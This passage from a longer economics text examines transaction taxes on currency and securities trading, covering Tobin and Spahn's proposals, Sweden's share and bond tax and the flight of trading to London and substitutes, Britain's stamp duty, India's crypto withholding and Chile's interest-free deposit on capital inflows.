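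Tobin thought heavy trading among dealers was largely a waste of talent. Spahn sees it as the way dealers get rid of risk, which lets them quote a price to an exporter at any time. If the tax makes each sale expensive, dealers will quote worse prices or hold back until the exchange rate is far enough out of line, and the rate will then move in jumps. Exempting dealers would not easily solve the problem, because everyone else would try to trade through them. Stotsky (1996), in *Why a Two-Tier Tobin Tax Won't Work*, also points out that dealers do not always trade in ways that steady the market.

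### Untaxed centres and substitutes

Frankel's greatest doubts were about enforcement. If only the G7 countries taxed conversions, he expected trading to move to Singapore and Luxembourg, and if those joined, to places like the Cayman Islands. Eichengreen and colleagues agreed that a tax in one country would fail, since French banks, for example, could send francs to their foreign branches and sell them there tax-free.

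They thought an international agreement was possible, since governments already enforced much more complicated rules on trade. Palley adds that many countries adopted common standards for how much capital banks must hold, which raised banks' costs without driving the business elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can record a currency trade in another office within seconds but cannot easily move its whole business to another regulator.

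Spahn proposed collecting the tax where trades are settled. Two banks may agree a trade between dollars and euros in the Cayman Islands, but the dollars still move between accounts in the United States and the euros between accounts in Europe. National payment systems could tax these transfers, although banks that settled trades outside those systems would have to report them. Spahn considered this technically feasible and thought the hard problems were political will, cooperation and legal enforcement.

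Even if the tax were worldwide, traders could try to avoid it by using substitutes for currency trades. A contract can pay out in dollars according to how far the Brazilian real has moved, without anyone having to exchange reais. Kasa notes that investors could also swap American government bonds for German ones and end up in almost the same position as if they had traded the currencies. Tobin's version would tax the bond swap, because it covered any purchase of an asset in another currency. The dollar contract is harder to tax, though its seller will often hedge by trading the currency itself and pay the tax then. Each extension of the tax to cover a substitute brings it closer to taxing ordinary domestic finance.

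Eichengreen, Tobin and Wyplosz also proposed a measure that one country could take alone while Europe prepared its common currency. Traders who want to bet against the franc must first obtain francs, and new loans of francs come mainly from French banks. Banks that lent to non-residents would have to place an interest-free deposit with the central bank. The deposit would automatically cost them more in a crisis, when interest rates rise.

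Spain had tried something similar in autumn 1992, but only for loans made through one type of contract, the currency swap. Within a week the gap between peseta interest rates at home and abroad was again too small to deter speculators. Spanish banks had apparently sent pesetas to their London subsidiaries. Eichengreen and colleagues concluded that such a rule had to cover all loans to non-residents, and that it only had to gain time for an orderly change in the exchange rate. They noted that Spain, Portugal and Ireland used controls, devalued, and stayed in the European system of linked exchange rates, while Italy and Britain had no controls and left it. Five countries in one crisis are weak evidence. Europe later created the euro without adopting the measure Eichengreen and colleagues proposed.

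### Spahn's two-rate version

A single tax rate high enough to stop an attack on a currency would also damage everyday trading. Spahn therefore proposed using two rates, first in *International Financial Flows and Transactions Taxes* (1995). In his 1996 version, ordinary conversions are taxed at 0.02% and derivatives, such as contracts to exchange currencies at a later date, at 0.01%. A surcharge applies only when the exchange rate leaves a band around a moving target that follows its recent average.

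Suppose the target is 100 and the band extends 2% each way. If the currency falls to 95, it is 3 points below the lower edge, and the surcharge takes a large fixed share of that gap. At a share of 80%, the surcharge is 2.4 points, or about 2.5% of the price. If the currency fell to 97 instead, the surcharge would be 0.8 points, so it grows as the currency moves further outside the band. The government also collects money during the attack, whereas a central bank defending the currency would spend its reserves or raise interest rates to painful levels. Spahn thought a few countries could start without waiting for the rest of the world.

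The design also lets a currency adjust, because the band moves with the market. But if the target is the average of the last ten trading days, a currency that loses 0.4% a day stays about 1.8% below it and never triggers the surcharge, even though it has fallen by 18% after ten weeks. Speculators who foresee this can still profit while paying only the low rate, so the surcharge slows a devaluation without preventing it. A slower average would catch the decline, but it would also delay changes that the economy needs. Spahn conceded that the surcharge could not stop speculation that begins with a sudden fear of default or a political crisis.

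Stotsky, who worked on tax policy at the International Monetary Fund, replied that traders would not know in advance what tax they would owe. Spahn had recognised this and proposed letting them renegotiate contracts when the surcharge began, which would leave many contracts uncertain. She expected dealers to widen their margins even in quiet periods. She also doubted that governments could run a tax that must respond to the market as quickly as monetary policy, since tax changes usually go through a slow political process. Traders could still avoid the tax by dealing abroad.

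The low rate also gives up most of what Tobin wanted. At 0.02%, three-month interest rates in two currencies can differ by only about 0.16 percentage points a year before arbitrage becomes profitable. While the exchange rate stays inside the band, Spahn's tax mainly raises revenue. In 2002 he estimated that a rate of 0.01% would raise €17–20 billion a year for the European Union and Switzerland.

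### Conversion taxes in force

No country has Tobin's tax as he described it, and none could have it alone, because he wanted a uniform rate everywhere. France and Belgium have passed laws for similar taxes, but neither tax has ever applied. France's 2001 law allows a rate of up to 0.1% and takes effect only if all other members of the European Union adopt such a tax. Belgium's 2004 law sets two rates, based on Spahn's model, and depends on the rest of the euro area adopting a tax too.

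Brazil does tax many currency conversions, at rates that depend on their purpose. In May 2025 the government raised the rate to 3.5% for card spending abroad, purchases of foreign cash and foreign loans of less than a year. Congress cancelled the increase in June, and a Supreme Court judge restored most of it in July. Under the restored rules, residents pay 1.1% to send money abroad for investment and 0.38% to bring it back. By Tobin's method, investors need an extra yield of 5.9 points a year on a three-month investment, or 1.5 points on a one-year investment, to cover this total of about 1.5%. These yields are not far below his 1978 figures.

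Brazil's tax on currency conversion doesn't create the room for monetary policy that Tobin wanted. Banks pay no tax when they trade currency with one another, and neither do foreigners who buy Brazilian shares and bonds, since Brazil ended its tax on their bond purchases in 2013. Both can still move money freely whenever interest rates differ.

In the United States, a 1% tax on money sent abroad took effect on 1 January 2026 under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. It applies only when the sender pays with cash, a money order or a cashier's cheque, so transfers paid for from an American bank account or with an American debit card are exempt. The tax is on sending money, not on converting it. A worker who sends dollars in cash to Ecuador, which uses the US dollar, owes the 1%, while a bank that changes a billion dollars into euros owes nothing.

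## Sweden's tax on share and bond trading, and where the trading went

Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 to 1991, and foreign investors paid less and less of the tax as they moved their trading to brokers abroad. The government wanted revenue rather than a barrier between markets, and trade unions resented the high pay of professional share traders. But the tax made trading more expensive in Stockholm and not in London, so economists still use Sweden as the standard example of a charge that covers only some of the places where people can trade.

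*Throwing sand in the gears*, a Swedish central bank study by Barr and Sellin, describes an earlier stamp duty of 0.3% on share trading, which began in 1908, partly to restrain speculation, and ended in 1979. The new tax was higher, and both the buyer and the seller paid it. Parliament doubled the rate in 1986 and later extended the tax to bonds and treasury bills (short-term government debt).

| From | Tax on shares, each side | Highest tax on bonds and bills, each side |
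|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1984 | 0.5% | none |
| 1 July 1986 | 1% | none |
| 1 January 1989 | 1% | 0.015% |
| 15 April 1990 | 1% | none |
| 1 January 1991 | 0.5% | none |
| 1 December 1991 | none | none |

Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, explain that the law taxed the services of registered Swedish brokers, so foreign investors could avoid the tax at almost no cost. A foreigner who bought Volvo shares from another foreigner through a London broker, for example, owed nothing. Swedish residents found the tax harder to avoid, because they needed a Swedish broker for any sizeable trade at home. They could set up a company abroad, but the state taxed the money they moved there at three times the tax on a purchase and sale, or 6% after 1986.

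### The move to London

The economist Steven Umlauf published the best-known estimates of how much trading left. *Financial Transactions Taxes*, a 1996 research paper for Canada's Parliament, reports his figures. After the government announced in 1986 that the tax rate would double, 60% of the trading in the 11 most traded classes of Swedish shares moved to London. Those 11 made up half of all Swedish share trading, so about 30% of the total moved. By 1990, more than half of all trading in Swedish shares was in London.

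Campbell and Froot used central bank data on how trading in large Swedish companies was split between Stockholm, London and New York. Foreigners could buy only some Swedish shares, so the two also looked at those shares separately.

| Stockholm's average share of trading | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Shares open to foreigners | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

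Stockholm's share of trading in Ericsson, the most heavily traded company, was only 27% in 1988 and 23% in 1989. The averages across companies look milder than Umlauf's figures partly because they give every company equal weight. A small company that traded mostly at home counts as much as Ericsson, even though far more money changed hands in Ericsson's shares.

The shares open to foreigners traded abroad more, and their trading also returned to Stockholm faster after the tax ended. Stockholm's portion of that trading rose by 10 percentage points between 1991 and 1992, compared with 4 points for all shares. Campbell and Froot concluded that foreigners had mostly responded to the tax by trading elsewhere, and Swedes by trading less.

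The most direct evidence comes from Frank Russell Securities, which tracked the trading costs of a group of large American institutions in many countries. From 1987 to 1990, the tax on buying and then selling Swedish shares through a Swedish broker was 2% in total. The institutions paid an average of 1.36% in 1987, about two thirds of the full tax, and 0.26% in 1990, or 13% of it. The legal rate did not change and their brokers' commissions stayed about the same, so the fall reflects avoidance. The fall took several years, which fits Campbell and Froot's view that brokers abroad needed time to build up staff and expertise in Swedish shares. The institutions hardly reduced their total trading in Swedish shares compared with their trading elsewhere.

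There are no comparable figures on Stockholm's share of trading before 1988, four years after the tax began, so the central bank data cannot show how much of the trading was in Stockholm before the tax. Figures are also missing for some companies in some years, so the average may have moved partly because the companies it covers changed. Stockholm's share was lowest in 1991, after the government had halved the rate. The data end in 1992, the first full year without the tax, so they do not show whether the rest of the trading returned later.

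Sweden was also removing its capital controls at this time, finishing in 1989. Barr and Sellin write that the loss of trading to London, New York and Oslo became especially clear after that. London was attracting business from other countries too. According to the Canadian paper, it had about a third of the trading in French and German companies, and its share of trading in Swiss companies rose from 16% to 22% in the two years to 1993. Some Swedish trading would probably have moved without the tax. But London's general growth cannot easily explain why Stockholm's share of trading in the shares open to foreigners rose by a quarter in the year after the tax ended.

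The tax still raised the cost of arbitrage between the two cities, because one of the two trades had to happen in Stockholm. An investor who bought Ericsson shares through a Swedish broker and sold them in London paid the 1% once, so the two prices could differ by up to about 1% before the trade became profitable. From 1987 dealers paid half the normal rate on trades with each other, which would have reduced that gap to about 0.5% for them. But the tax did not make it harder to leave Stockholm, since foreign investors who did not care whether the two prices matched could trade in London instead.

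By 1988 the tax on shares brought in about 4 billion kronor a year, but the Canadian paper reports that a fall in capital gains tax revenue cancelled out almost all of this, as investors sold fewer shares in Sweden and share prices declined. Barr and Sellin note that some of the loss was automatic, because investors could deduct the trading tax from their capital gains tax.

Share prices fell 2.2% on 24 October 1983, the day the government announced the tax, and 5.35% over the 30 days before, possibly because the news had leaked. In a published comment on Campbell and Froot's paper, the economist René Stulz shows how a tax on trading lowers a share's price. Each buyer offers less because they must pay the tax and because the next buyer, who must also pay it, will offer less too. Stulz assumed a tax of 0.5% each time the share changes hands, a sale every two years and a discount rate of 8%.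 The loss in value is then 0.5% + 0.5% / 1.08² + 0.5% / 1.08⁴ and so on, which adds up to 3.5%. In Sweden the buyer and seller together paid 1% at first. If shares changed hands every three years, the same calculation gives a loss of about 4.9%, close to the 5.35% fall. Other news may also have moved prices in those 30 days, so the match is only suggestive.

### Why bond trading fell further

The government extended the tax to bonds after several large losses on interest-rate futures and options in early 1987. The city of Stockholm lost 450 million kronor and the insurance company Folksam lost 300 million. Stig Malm, who chaired both Folksam and the Trade Union Council, called for a tax on what he considered socially worthless trading. The government's official reason was to treat bonds and shares alike.

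Barr and Sellin list eleven tax rates on debt, from 0.0005% for debt due within 45 days to 0.015% for bonds with at least five years left. The government set lower rates for shorter debt so that an investor who bought one long bond would pay about as much tax as someone who bought a series of short bills. Campbell and Froot give the highest rate as "fifteen basis points", which would be 0.15%. But their own example of a 0.03% tax for buying and selling a bond of more than five years matches Barr and Sellin's 0.015% on each trade, so they probably misplaced a decimal point.

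Trading nevertheless collapsed. In the first week of the tax, bond trading was about 85% below its summer 1987 average, and trading in futures on bonds and bills was about 98% lower. Options trading almost disappeared, and one of Sweden's two options exchanges later closed, partly as a result. Trading in treasury bills, which were taxed at the lowest rates, fell by only about 20%. Turnover in the Swedish money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989.

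The 85% and 98% falls compare one week with a period about eighteen months earlier, so they also reflect other changes during that time. Much of the fall in futures trading came before the tax took effect. Campbell and Froot suggest that traders left early because they did not want to hold contracts that might soon be hard to sell. Trading in bonds, bills and futures rose again after the government abolished the tax in April 1990, which strengthens the case that the tax caused most of the fall.

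Bond trading reacted more strongly partly because dealers earn very little on each trade. If a dealer buys a long bond and sells it the next day, the tax on the two trades is 0.03% of the bond's value. At an interest rate of 11%, the bond earns almost exactly 0.03% in a day, so the tax takes all of the interest.

Campbell and Froot emphasise another reason, which is that traders could easily find untaxed substitutes inside Sweden. Nothing else pays exactly what a Volvo share pays, so an investor who wanted to avoid the share tax had to find another broker. An investor in government bonds mostly wants a certain pattern of interest payments, and many contracts can supply that:

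- In a forward rate agreement, two parties fix an interest rate for a future period and later pay each other the difference from the market rate. This gives nearly the same result as a futures contract on bills or bonds. By mid-1989 dealers were setting the agreements to expire on the same dates as the futures they replaced.
- In a swap, two parties exchange one stream of interest payments for another, typically a fixed rate for a variable one. Swaps replaced futures on longer bonds.
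- Variable-rate notes reset their interest every three months, and their holders traded them directly with each other. As no broker took part, no tax was due.
- Trading also grew in debentures, a type of bond that the tax did not cover.

Little of this trading moved abroad, although people could trade krona bonds there, because the substitutes at home were cheaper than trading in London. A government that checked only whether trading was leaving the country would have missed most of the avoidance.

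The finance ministry expected the tax on bonds and bills to raise about 1.5 billion kronor a year. It raised about 50 million a year on average, and 80 million at most. The tax also raised the government's borrowing costs, since investors wanted a higher return on bonds that were harder to sell. After the tax ended, bond yields fell relative to bill yields.

When the government abolished the share tax in 1991, it said the tax hurt small investors and made it harder for small and medium-sized firms to raise money by selling shares. Sweden was also about to enter the European Economic Area and did not want its stock exchange to be at a disadvantage. The budget was balanced by then, which made the decision easier.

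### The British stamp duty

Britain has taxed share purchases for far longer than Sweden did and collected much more. Its stamp duty, which only the buyer pays, was 2% in the late 1970s, 1% from 1984 and 0.5% from October 1986. When Sweden abolished its tax in 1991, Britain was still collecting about £800 million a year.

Britain, unlike Sweden, taxes the registration of a new owner of a British company's shares, wherever the trade takes place. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011), written for its proposed tax on financial transactions, this is hard to avoid because a buyer who signs the papers abroad still needs the company to register the change of ownership. Nobody may use an unstamped document for that or as evidence in court. Most shares now change hands electronically through a settlement system called CREST, which collects the tax from the buyer automatically.

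Using a foreign broker therefore does not avoid the British tax. The American institutions that mostly escaped the Swedish tax paid close to the full 0.5% in Britain. Contrary to the Canadian paper, non-residents do pay the British tax, apart from a minor exception that Campbell and Froot mention for some trades between two foreigners. Persaud (2014), who argues for such taxes in *Taxing Transactions in Financial Derivatives*, estimates that up to 60% of those who pay the British duty live abroad. They pay because they want legal title to the shares.

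Britain also loses some of its tax base. Buying a futures contract on British shares involves no stamp duty, and an option is liable only when its holder uses it to buy the shares. In 1992, traders exchanged 2.6 million futures contracts on the FTSE 100 index of large companies, 52% more than the year before. Trading in London was also lower than in America, at 62% of the American level relative to the value of the companies.

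Jackson and O'Donnell, two economists at the Bank of England, estimated in 1985 that a 1% rise in the total cost of trading reduces British trading by about 1.7% in the long run. If so, the duty, which made up about half the total cost, reduced turnover by more than half. But they started with 37 unknown coefficients and only 83 observations, which makes it easy to find patterns that are not really there. Campbell and Froot also point out that governments often cut these taxes because trading is leaving, so a loss of trading can cause a tax change as well as result from one.

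The same estimates imply that a given tax reduces trading more where trading costs are already low. Campbell and Froot calculated what would happen if the United States adopted the British rate of 0.5%. The large American investors in their data paid about 0.3% to trade shares at home, so the tax would raise their cost to 0.8%. If trading is inversely proportional to its cost, 0.3 / 0.8, or about 38%, would remain. With the higher British estimate of how strongly trading responds to cost, 19% would remain. The tax would then raise between $2 billion and $4 billion a year, compared with the $10 billion that the Congressional Budget Office had predicted.

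### The charge for leaving the register

An investor can own a British share without appearing in the company's register. A bank buys the shares, keeps them in its own name and issues receipts that entitle their holders to the dividends and to the shares themselves. Banks issue such receipts mainly for trading in the United States, where people call them American depositary receipts. The bank remains the registered owner in Britain however many times a receipt changes hands in New York, and none of those trades is liable for stamp duty.

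Britain therefore charges 1.5%, three times the normal rate, when shares enter such an arrangement. The same rate applies to clearance services, which keep their own ownership records so that shares can change hands without an entry in the company's register. Campbell and Froot describe a similar charge on Eurotunnel, the Channel Tunnel company, which had registered shares in Britain and shares in France that belonged to whoever held the certificate. Anyone who converted British shares into French ones paid the triple rate.

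Unlike the Swedish tax and Britain's ordinary 0.5% tax on share purchases, Britain's 1.5% charge on converting shares into depositary receipts is a boundary charge. Investors pay it to move an asset from one market to another and can then trade the receipts as often as they like. The charge equals the ordinary tax on three purchases. If a receipt changes hands ten times before someone exchanges it for the share, Britain collects 1.5% instead of the 5% it would have collected on ten registered purchases. The charge therefore favours active traders, and Campbell and Froot think it makes up for the lost tax only "to some extent".

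The 1.5% charge also affects prices in one direction only, because it applies when a share is turned into a receipt but not when a receipt is turned back into a share. Leaving other costs aside, the receipt can be up to about 1.5% more expensive in New York than the share is in London before arbitrage brings in new receipts. If the receipt becomes cheaper than the share, traders can buy receipts, exchange them for shares and sell those in London without triggering the charge. The charge therefore limits the price link only when Americans want more receipts than already exist, and not during an American sell-off.

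British shares still traded in New York despite the charge. Campbell and Froot found that depositary receipts made up about 16% of all trading in British shares and receipts in the second half of 1992, and a large part of the receipt trading took place in London.

The charge has since become narrower, but its rate has not changed. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain could not apply it when a company issued new shares into a clearance service. After Britain left the European Union, the government changed its own law to the same effect. The UK government's *Stamp Taxes on Shares* (2023) announced the end of the 1.5% charge on new shares and on transfers that form part of raising capital. A company can therefore sell new shares to American investors without paying the charge, but a holder who moves existing shares to the American market generally still pays it.

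In April 2025 HMRC (2025), the British tax authority, asked for views on simplifying the 1.5% charge. In November 2025 the government exempted newly listed companies from the ordinary 0.5% charge for three years, but not from the 1.5% charge. Shoosmiths' *Securities transfer tax* (2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 the government published a draft law for a Securities Transfer Tax to replace stamp duty and its electronic counterpart. The government confirmed the change for late 2027 in its budget of 28 October, according to Investment Week's *Stamp Duty on shares to be replaced by Securities Transfer Tax* (2026).

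The new tax will keep both rates. Macfarlanes' *New UK securities transfer tax*, a law firm's summary, explains that the reason for the 1.5% rate is still that later trades in the receipts or in the clearance service's records will be free of tax. The government expects no change in revenue, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Tax odyssey II*. The draft also keeps the old duty's main protection. Under a clause in the UK government's *Modernisation of stamp taxes on shares*, a company may not register a transfer until it has confirmation of the tax.

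KPMG's *Details of the new securities transfer tax published* explains that a clearance service will still be able to choose how to pay. It can pay 1.5% on shares that enter its system, or opt for the ordinary 0.5% and account for the tax on trades inside the system. The first option would be better for a service whose customers trade often, and the second would be better for one whose customers hold shares for years. The state can offer the second option only because it trusts the service to report those trades.

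### India's 1% deduction on crypto trades

A cryptocurrency has no company register that could refuse to record a buyer who hasn't paid the tax. Since 1 July 2022, anyone who pays an Indian resident for a crypto token has had to withhold 1% of the price and send it to the tax office. Exchanges normally do this for trades on their platforms. The government wanted both the money and a record of who was trading.

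The seller can set the 1% against income tax later, so it works more like an interest-free deposit than a final tax. The cost is small for an occasional seller. But someone who sells a whole holding and buys it back every day would have about half of the money tied up with the tax office after 69 sales (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5), so a trader who relies on small price differences cannot work this way.

The Esya Centre, a think tank in New Delhi, estimated that more than $3.8 billion of trading moved from Indian to foreign exchanges between February and October 2022. The government had announced the 1% deduction in February, together with a 30% tax on crypto gains that took effect in April and did not let traders offset their losses. Both gave people reasons to leave, so it is hard to tell how much of the move the deduction caused. Crypto prices also fell that year, which reduced trading in many countries.

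In December 2023 India's financial intelligence unit sent notices to nine foreign exchanges, including Binance, the world's largest, for not registering under the country's money-laundering law. The government then blocked their websites and apps, and Binance and some others later registered. Revenue from the deduction rose from about 2.2 billion rupees in its first nine months to 3.6 billion in the next financial year and 5.1 billion in the year to March 2025. Crypto prices also rose a lot over that period, so the increase does not prove that traders came back.

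At 1%, revenue of 5.1 billion rupees corresponds to about 510 billion rupees of taxed trading. The TIOL Knowledge Foundation, an Indian tax research group, estimated that Indians traded about 4.9 trillion rupees on foreign exchanges between October 2024 and October 2025. If that is roughly right, the deduction applied to only about a tenth of that trading, more than three years after it began. The estimate is uncertain because foreign exchanges do not publish their customers' trading by country, but it would have to be nearly five times too high for most of the trading to have been taxed.

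On paper, the Indian rule covers more than Sweden's did, because it applies to any payment to a resident wherever the exchange is. Indian exchanges apply it, but many foreign ones have not. A trader who uses a foreign exchange gets the same bitcoin, and the bitcoin network records transfers whether or not anyone has paid tax. Trades inside an exchange usually do not appear on that network.

### Choosing what to tax

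A tax on trading lasts if it falls on something that traders need and cannot get elsewhere. Traders in Sweden could use brokers in London instead of Swedish ones, and could find close substitutes for taxed bonds in Stockholm. Registered ownership of a British company's shares has no exact substitute, though many investors will accept an inexact one.

| Tax | What triggers payment | Cheapest way round it | What the trader gives up |
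|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, shares | Use of a Swedish broker | A foreign broker | Almost nothing |
| Sweden, bonds | Use of a Swedish broker to trade taxed debt or futures | Forward agreements, swaps and variable-rate notes | Almost nothing |
| Britain, shares | Registration of a new owner | Derivatives, or receipts after a 1.5% charge | Votes, in the case of derivatives |
| India, crypto | Payment to an Indian resident, mostly collected by Indian exchanges | A foreign exchange | Some legal protection and easy payment in rupees |

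Like Sweden, other countries have taxed trades only when a domestic intermediary took part. The European Commission noted in 2011 that Belgium's tax was due only if a Belgian professional took part in the trade, and Switzerland's only if a Swiss securities dealer did. The Canadian paper reports that Swiss stamp taxes helped drive investment funds to Luxembourg and bond trading to London. Belgium partly closed this gap in 2017 by extending its tax to orders that Belgian residents place with foreign brokers.

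Campbell and Froot argue that no set of rates can tax what an investor ends up with, so that a share and a contract that copies it are taxed equally. An option gives the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A trader can copy a year's ownership of the share by trading options many times, or copy an option by trading the share many times. If options are free of tax, people will use them to replace shares. If the state taxes each option purchase, an investor who needs many option trades to copy a share pays too much, and one who buys a single option for protection may pay too little.

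Another reason taxing the option's price fails is that a designer can always create a contract that costs less and moves more with the share. A futures contract, for example, costs nothing when the two sides agree on it. The state could instead tax the number of shares that each option currently stands for, but this number changes whenever the share price moves. Stulz adds that many of these contracts have no agreed method of valuation.

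Stulz was also concerned about who would pay the tax. Arranging a private contract to replace a share sale costs about the same for a thousand shares as for a million, so large investors can afford to avoid the tax but small ones cannot. This is a problem for anyone who wants such a tax to slow down professional traders, because they are best able to escape it.

Even a well-chosen tax base erodes when investors can find other ways to make the same trade, which takes very little time on electronic markets. In 2012 France began taxing purchases of shares in its largest companies, wherever the trade takes place, and Italy introduced a similar tax in 2013. Coelho (2014) studied both taxes and found that investors reacted much more strongly than the older evidence from trading floors would suggest. Investors brought purchases forward, moved between trading platforms and switched to other instruments.

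Stulz thought that countries determined to keep taxing and regulating securities might again restrict the movement of money across their borders. Foreign markets in their shares would then dry up, and trading would return home, where traders could not avoid the tax.

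## Chile's interest-free deposit on incoming capital

From June 1991, Chile required anyone who borrowed abroad to leave part of the loan with the central bank in an interest-free deposit, known in Chile as the *encaje*. This charged foreign money as it entered the country, before it was used to buy shares or bonds. Sweden's tax was mainly meant to raise revenue, whereas Chile's central bank wanted to keep domestic interest rates above foreign ones, so the deposit is a more direct test of whether such a charge can loosen the link between two markets.

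Inflation in Chile was 27% in 1990, and the central bank kept interest rates high to bring it down. Interest on 90-day loans averaged 8.8% a year above inflation between 1990 and 1997, according to *El encaje y la entrada neta de capitales* (Le Fort and Lehmann, 2003). Chile was also regaining access to foreign lenders after the debt crisis of the 1980s, so investors could borrow dollars at lower rates, change them into pesos and lend the pesos in Chile. Their demand for pesos pushed the currency up and hurt exporters, who had led the country's recovery. The central bank could hold the peso down by buying dollars with new pesos, but that would loosen the monetary policy it was trying to tighten.

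The economist José De Gregorio, who later became governor of Chile's central bank, describes the deposit as an attempt to have both high interest rates and competitive exports. He adds in *Comment on "Capital Flows, Real Exchange Rates, and Capital Controls"* (2000) that discouraging short-term "hot money" became an official aim only later.

### The rule and its revisions

At first the deposit applied only to new foreign credit. When investors found other ways to bring money in, the central bank extended the rule to those too. De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés (2000), in *Controls on Capital Inflows*, list the main changes.

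| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 20% of new foreign credit, for the term of the loan, with a minimum of 90 days and a maximum of one year |
| During 1992 | 30%, for a full year whatever the term of the loan |
| January 1995 | Deposits in dollars only |
| July 1995 | Extension to existing Chilean shares that trade in New York as depositary receipts |
| October 1996 | Exemption for direct investment limited to productive projects |
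| December 1996 | Exemption for loans under $200,000 |
| March 1997 | Exemption limited to loans under $100,000 |
| June 1998 | 10% |
| September 1998 | 0% |

The last two changes came when money was leaving Chile and the peso was under pressure, so the bank no longer had any reason to discourage inflows. It kept the rule at a rate of zero until 2001. A separate control required foreign investors in shares and businesses to keep their money in Chile for a minimum period, at first three years and later one, which makes the effects of the deposit harder to isolate.

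### What the deposit cost an investor

De Gregorio and colleagues calculated the deposit's cost from an investor's cash flows. In their calculation, the investor borrows one dollar abroad at an annual interest rate of i* and lends in Chile for k months, while the central bank holds a fraction u of the dollar for h months.

1. At the start, the investor deposits u and lends the remaining 1 − u in Chile at an annual rate of i_k.
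2. After k months, the Chilean borrower repays the investor, who now owes (1 + i*)^(k/12) abroad.
3. After h months, the central bank returns u without interest.

The investor breaks even if the money from Chile, carried forward to month h at the foreign interest rate, plus the returned deposit equals what the original debt would have grown to by then:

(1 − u)(1 + i_k)^(k/12) × (1 + i*)^((h − k)/12) + u = (1 + i*)^(h/12)

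If interest simply grows in proportion to time, this reduces to a short formula for the extra annual yield that the investor needs in Chile:

extra yield = i* × u/(1 − u) × h/k

An investor who borrows $100 at 6% and must deposit 30% of it at the central bank for a year pays $1.80 in interest on the $30, which earns nothing. Recovering that $1.80 from the other $70 takes an extra return of 2.57%. An investor who stays for a year therefore needs to earn about 2.6 percentage points more than the foreign interest rate. One who stays for three months has to recover the same $1.80 in a quarter of the time, which takes about 10.3 points a year, or 10.7 by the exact equation.

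De Gregorio and colleagues give a lower figure in their text, 7% a year for a 90-day loan, and about 2.5% for a 12-month loan. Their table of costs, which assumes a foreign interest rate of 6%, lists both 7.13 points (from the exact equation) and 10.29 points (from the short formula) for three months. The two methods should not differ that much. The columns probably use different interest rates, because the 7.13 points and the same column's 1.74 points for 12 months both fit a foreign rate of about 4%. At 6%, the three-month cost is between 10 and 11 points.

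The $1.80 is the same whether the money stays for a month or ten years, so the deposit works like a one-off entry fee of about 2.6% of the money the investor puts to use. A Tobin tax of 1.3% on each conversion would cost about the same for a round trip, though the deposit did not apply to payments for imports or to outgoing money. Investors could pay the central bank a fee instead of making the deposit. The bank based the fee on Libor, the interest rate on dollar loans between banks in London, and by October 1992 it was adding 4 percentage points to that rate, which made the fee more expensive than the deposit.

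Under the original 1991 rule, the deposit on a loan of between three months and a year lasted as long as the loan. For these loans h equals k in the formula, so the extra yield does not depend on the length of the loan, as it would with an entry fee. The table compares the two rules at a foreign interest rate of 6%.

| Length of stay | 1991 rule: extra yield needed (points a year) | 1992 rule: extra yield needed (points a year) |
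|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.5 | 30.9 |
| Three months | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Six months | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| One year | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Three years | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Under the first version, an investor who stayed for three months paid no more per year than one who stayed for twelve. Chile created the strong penalty on short-term money in 1992 by fixing the holding period.

The cost also depends on foreign interest rates, which the Chilean authorities did not control. If the foreign rate falls from 6% to 3%, the entry fee falls from 2.6% to 1.3%, just as the higher rates in Chile become more attractive. To keep the fee at 2.6%, the central bank would have to raise the deposit from 30% to 46%. Until January 1995, investors could also reduce the fee by making the deposit in a currency with a lower interest rate. A deposit in yen at 2% would have cost about 0.9% instead of 2.6%.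 De Gregorio and colleagues found that investors used this option only in the second half of 1994.

### The gap between Chilean and foreign interest rates

An investor who lends pesos for 90 days can remove the exchange-rate risk by agreeing today on the rate for changing them back into dollars. Without barriers, arbitrage makes the cost of this forward contract equal to the difference between peso and dollar interest rates. De Gregorio and colleagues compared the forward cost with the interest rate difference for Chile between 1994 and 1997 and found that the gap ranged from zero to about 3 percentage points a year.

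The deposit created a no-arbitrage band in only one direction, because money could leave Chile without a deposit. It therefore allowed Chilean interest rates to stay above foreign rates but did not help the central bank keep them below, as it might want to do in a recession.

The upper limit of 3 points is well below the 10 points that a three-month investor would need, but an investor can pay the entry cost once and keep replacing 90-day notes as they mature. Over a year the cost is 2.6 points, close to the observed limit. An investor who has already paid can also stay on if Chilean rates rise further. Herrera and Rodrigo Valdés, in the central bank paper *The Effect of Capital Controls on Interest Rate Differentials*, modelled investors who consider these options and face costs both to enter and to leave. Using figures for Chile, they found that the deposit could support a considerably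 smaller gap than the simple formula suggests. De Gregorio puts that gap at 1 to 2 points at most, and warns that a central bank that overestimates the deposit's effect may raise interest rates too far and attract more money.

### Effects on inflows, interest rates and the peso

The central bank tightened the rule when a lot of money was coming in, so a simple comparison would show large inflows alongside a high charge and make the deposit look useless, or even attractive to investors. De Gregorio and colleagues tried to avoid this with instrumental-variable regressions. These predict the current values of the economic variables from earlier values, which today's inflows cannot have influenced, and then relate inflows to those predictions.

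One study used quarterly data from 1988 to mid-1998 and controlled for the interest-rate gap, economic growth, the current account and Chile's credit rating. It found that the deposit reduced short-term inflows by 0.5% to 1.0% of GDP a quarter but had no significant effect on total inflows, which also include long-term loans, share purchases and direct investment. Foreigners apparently brought in about as much money as they would have without the deposit, but left it in Chile for longer.

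The size of the deposit's effect is a reason to be careful with the first result. In the regressions, it was 5 to 10 times larger than the effect of the interest-rate gap. The two should be about equal, because a one-point rise in the cost of the deposit and a one-point fall in the gap both take a point from investors' profit. De Gregorio and colleagues give two possible explanations. Errors in measuring investors' expectations for the peso could have made the interest-rate effect look too small. Or borrowers may have relabelled short-term loans as long-term ones, which would lower the short-term figure without changing what crossed the border. A change in the interest-rate gap gives borrowers no reason to do this.

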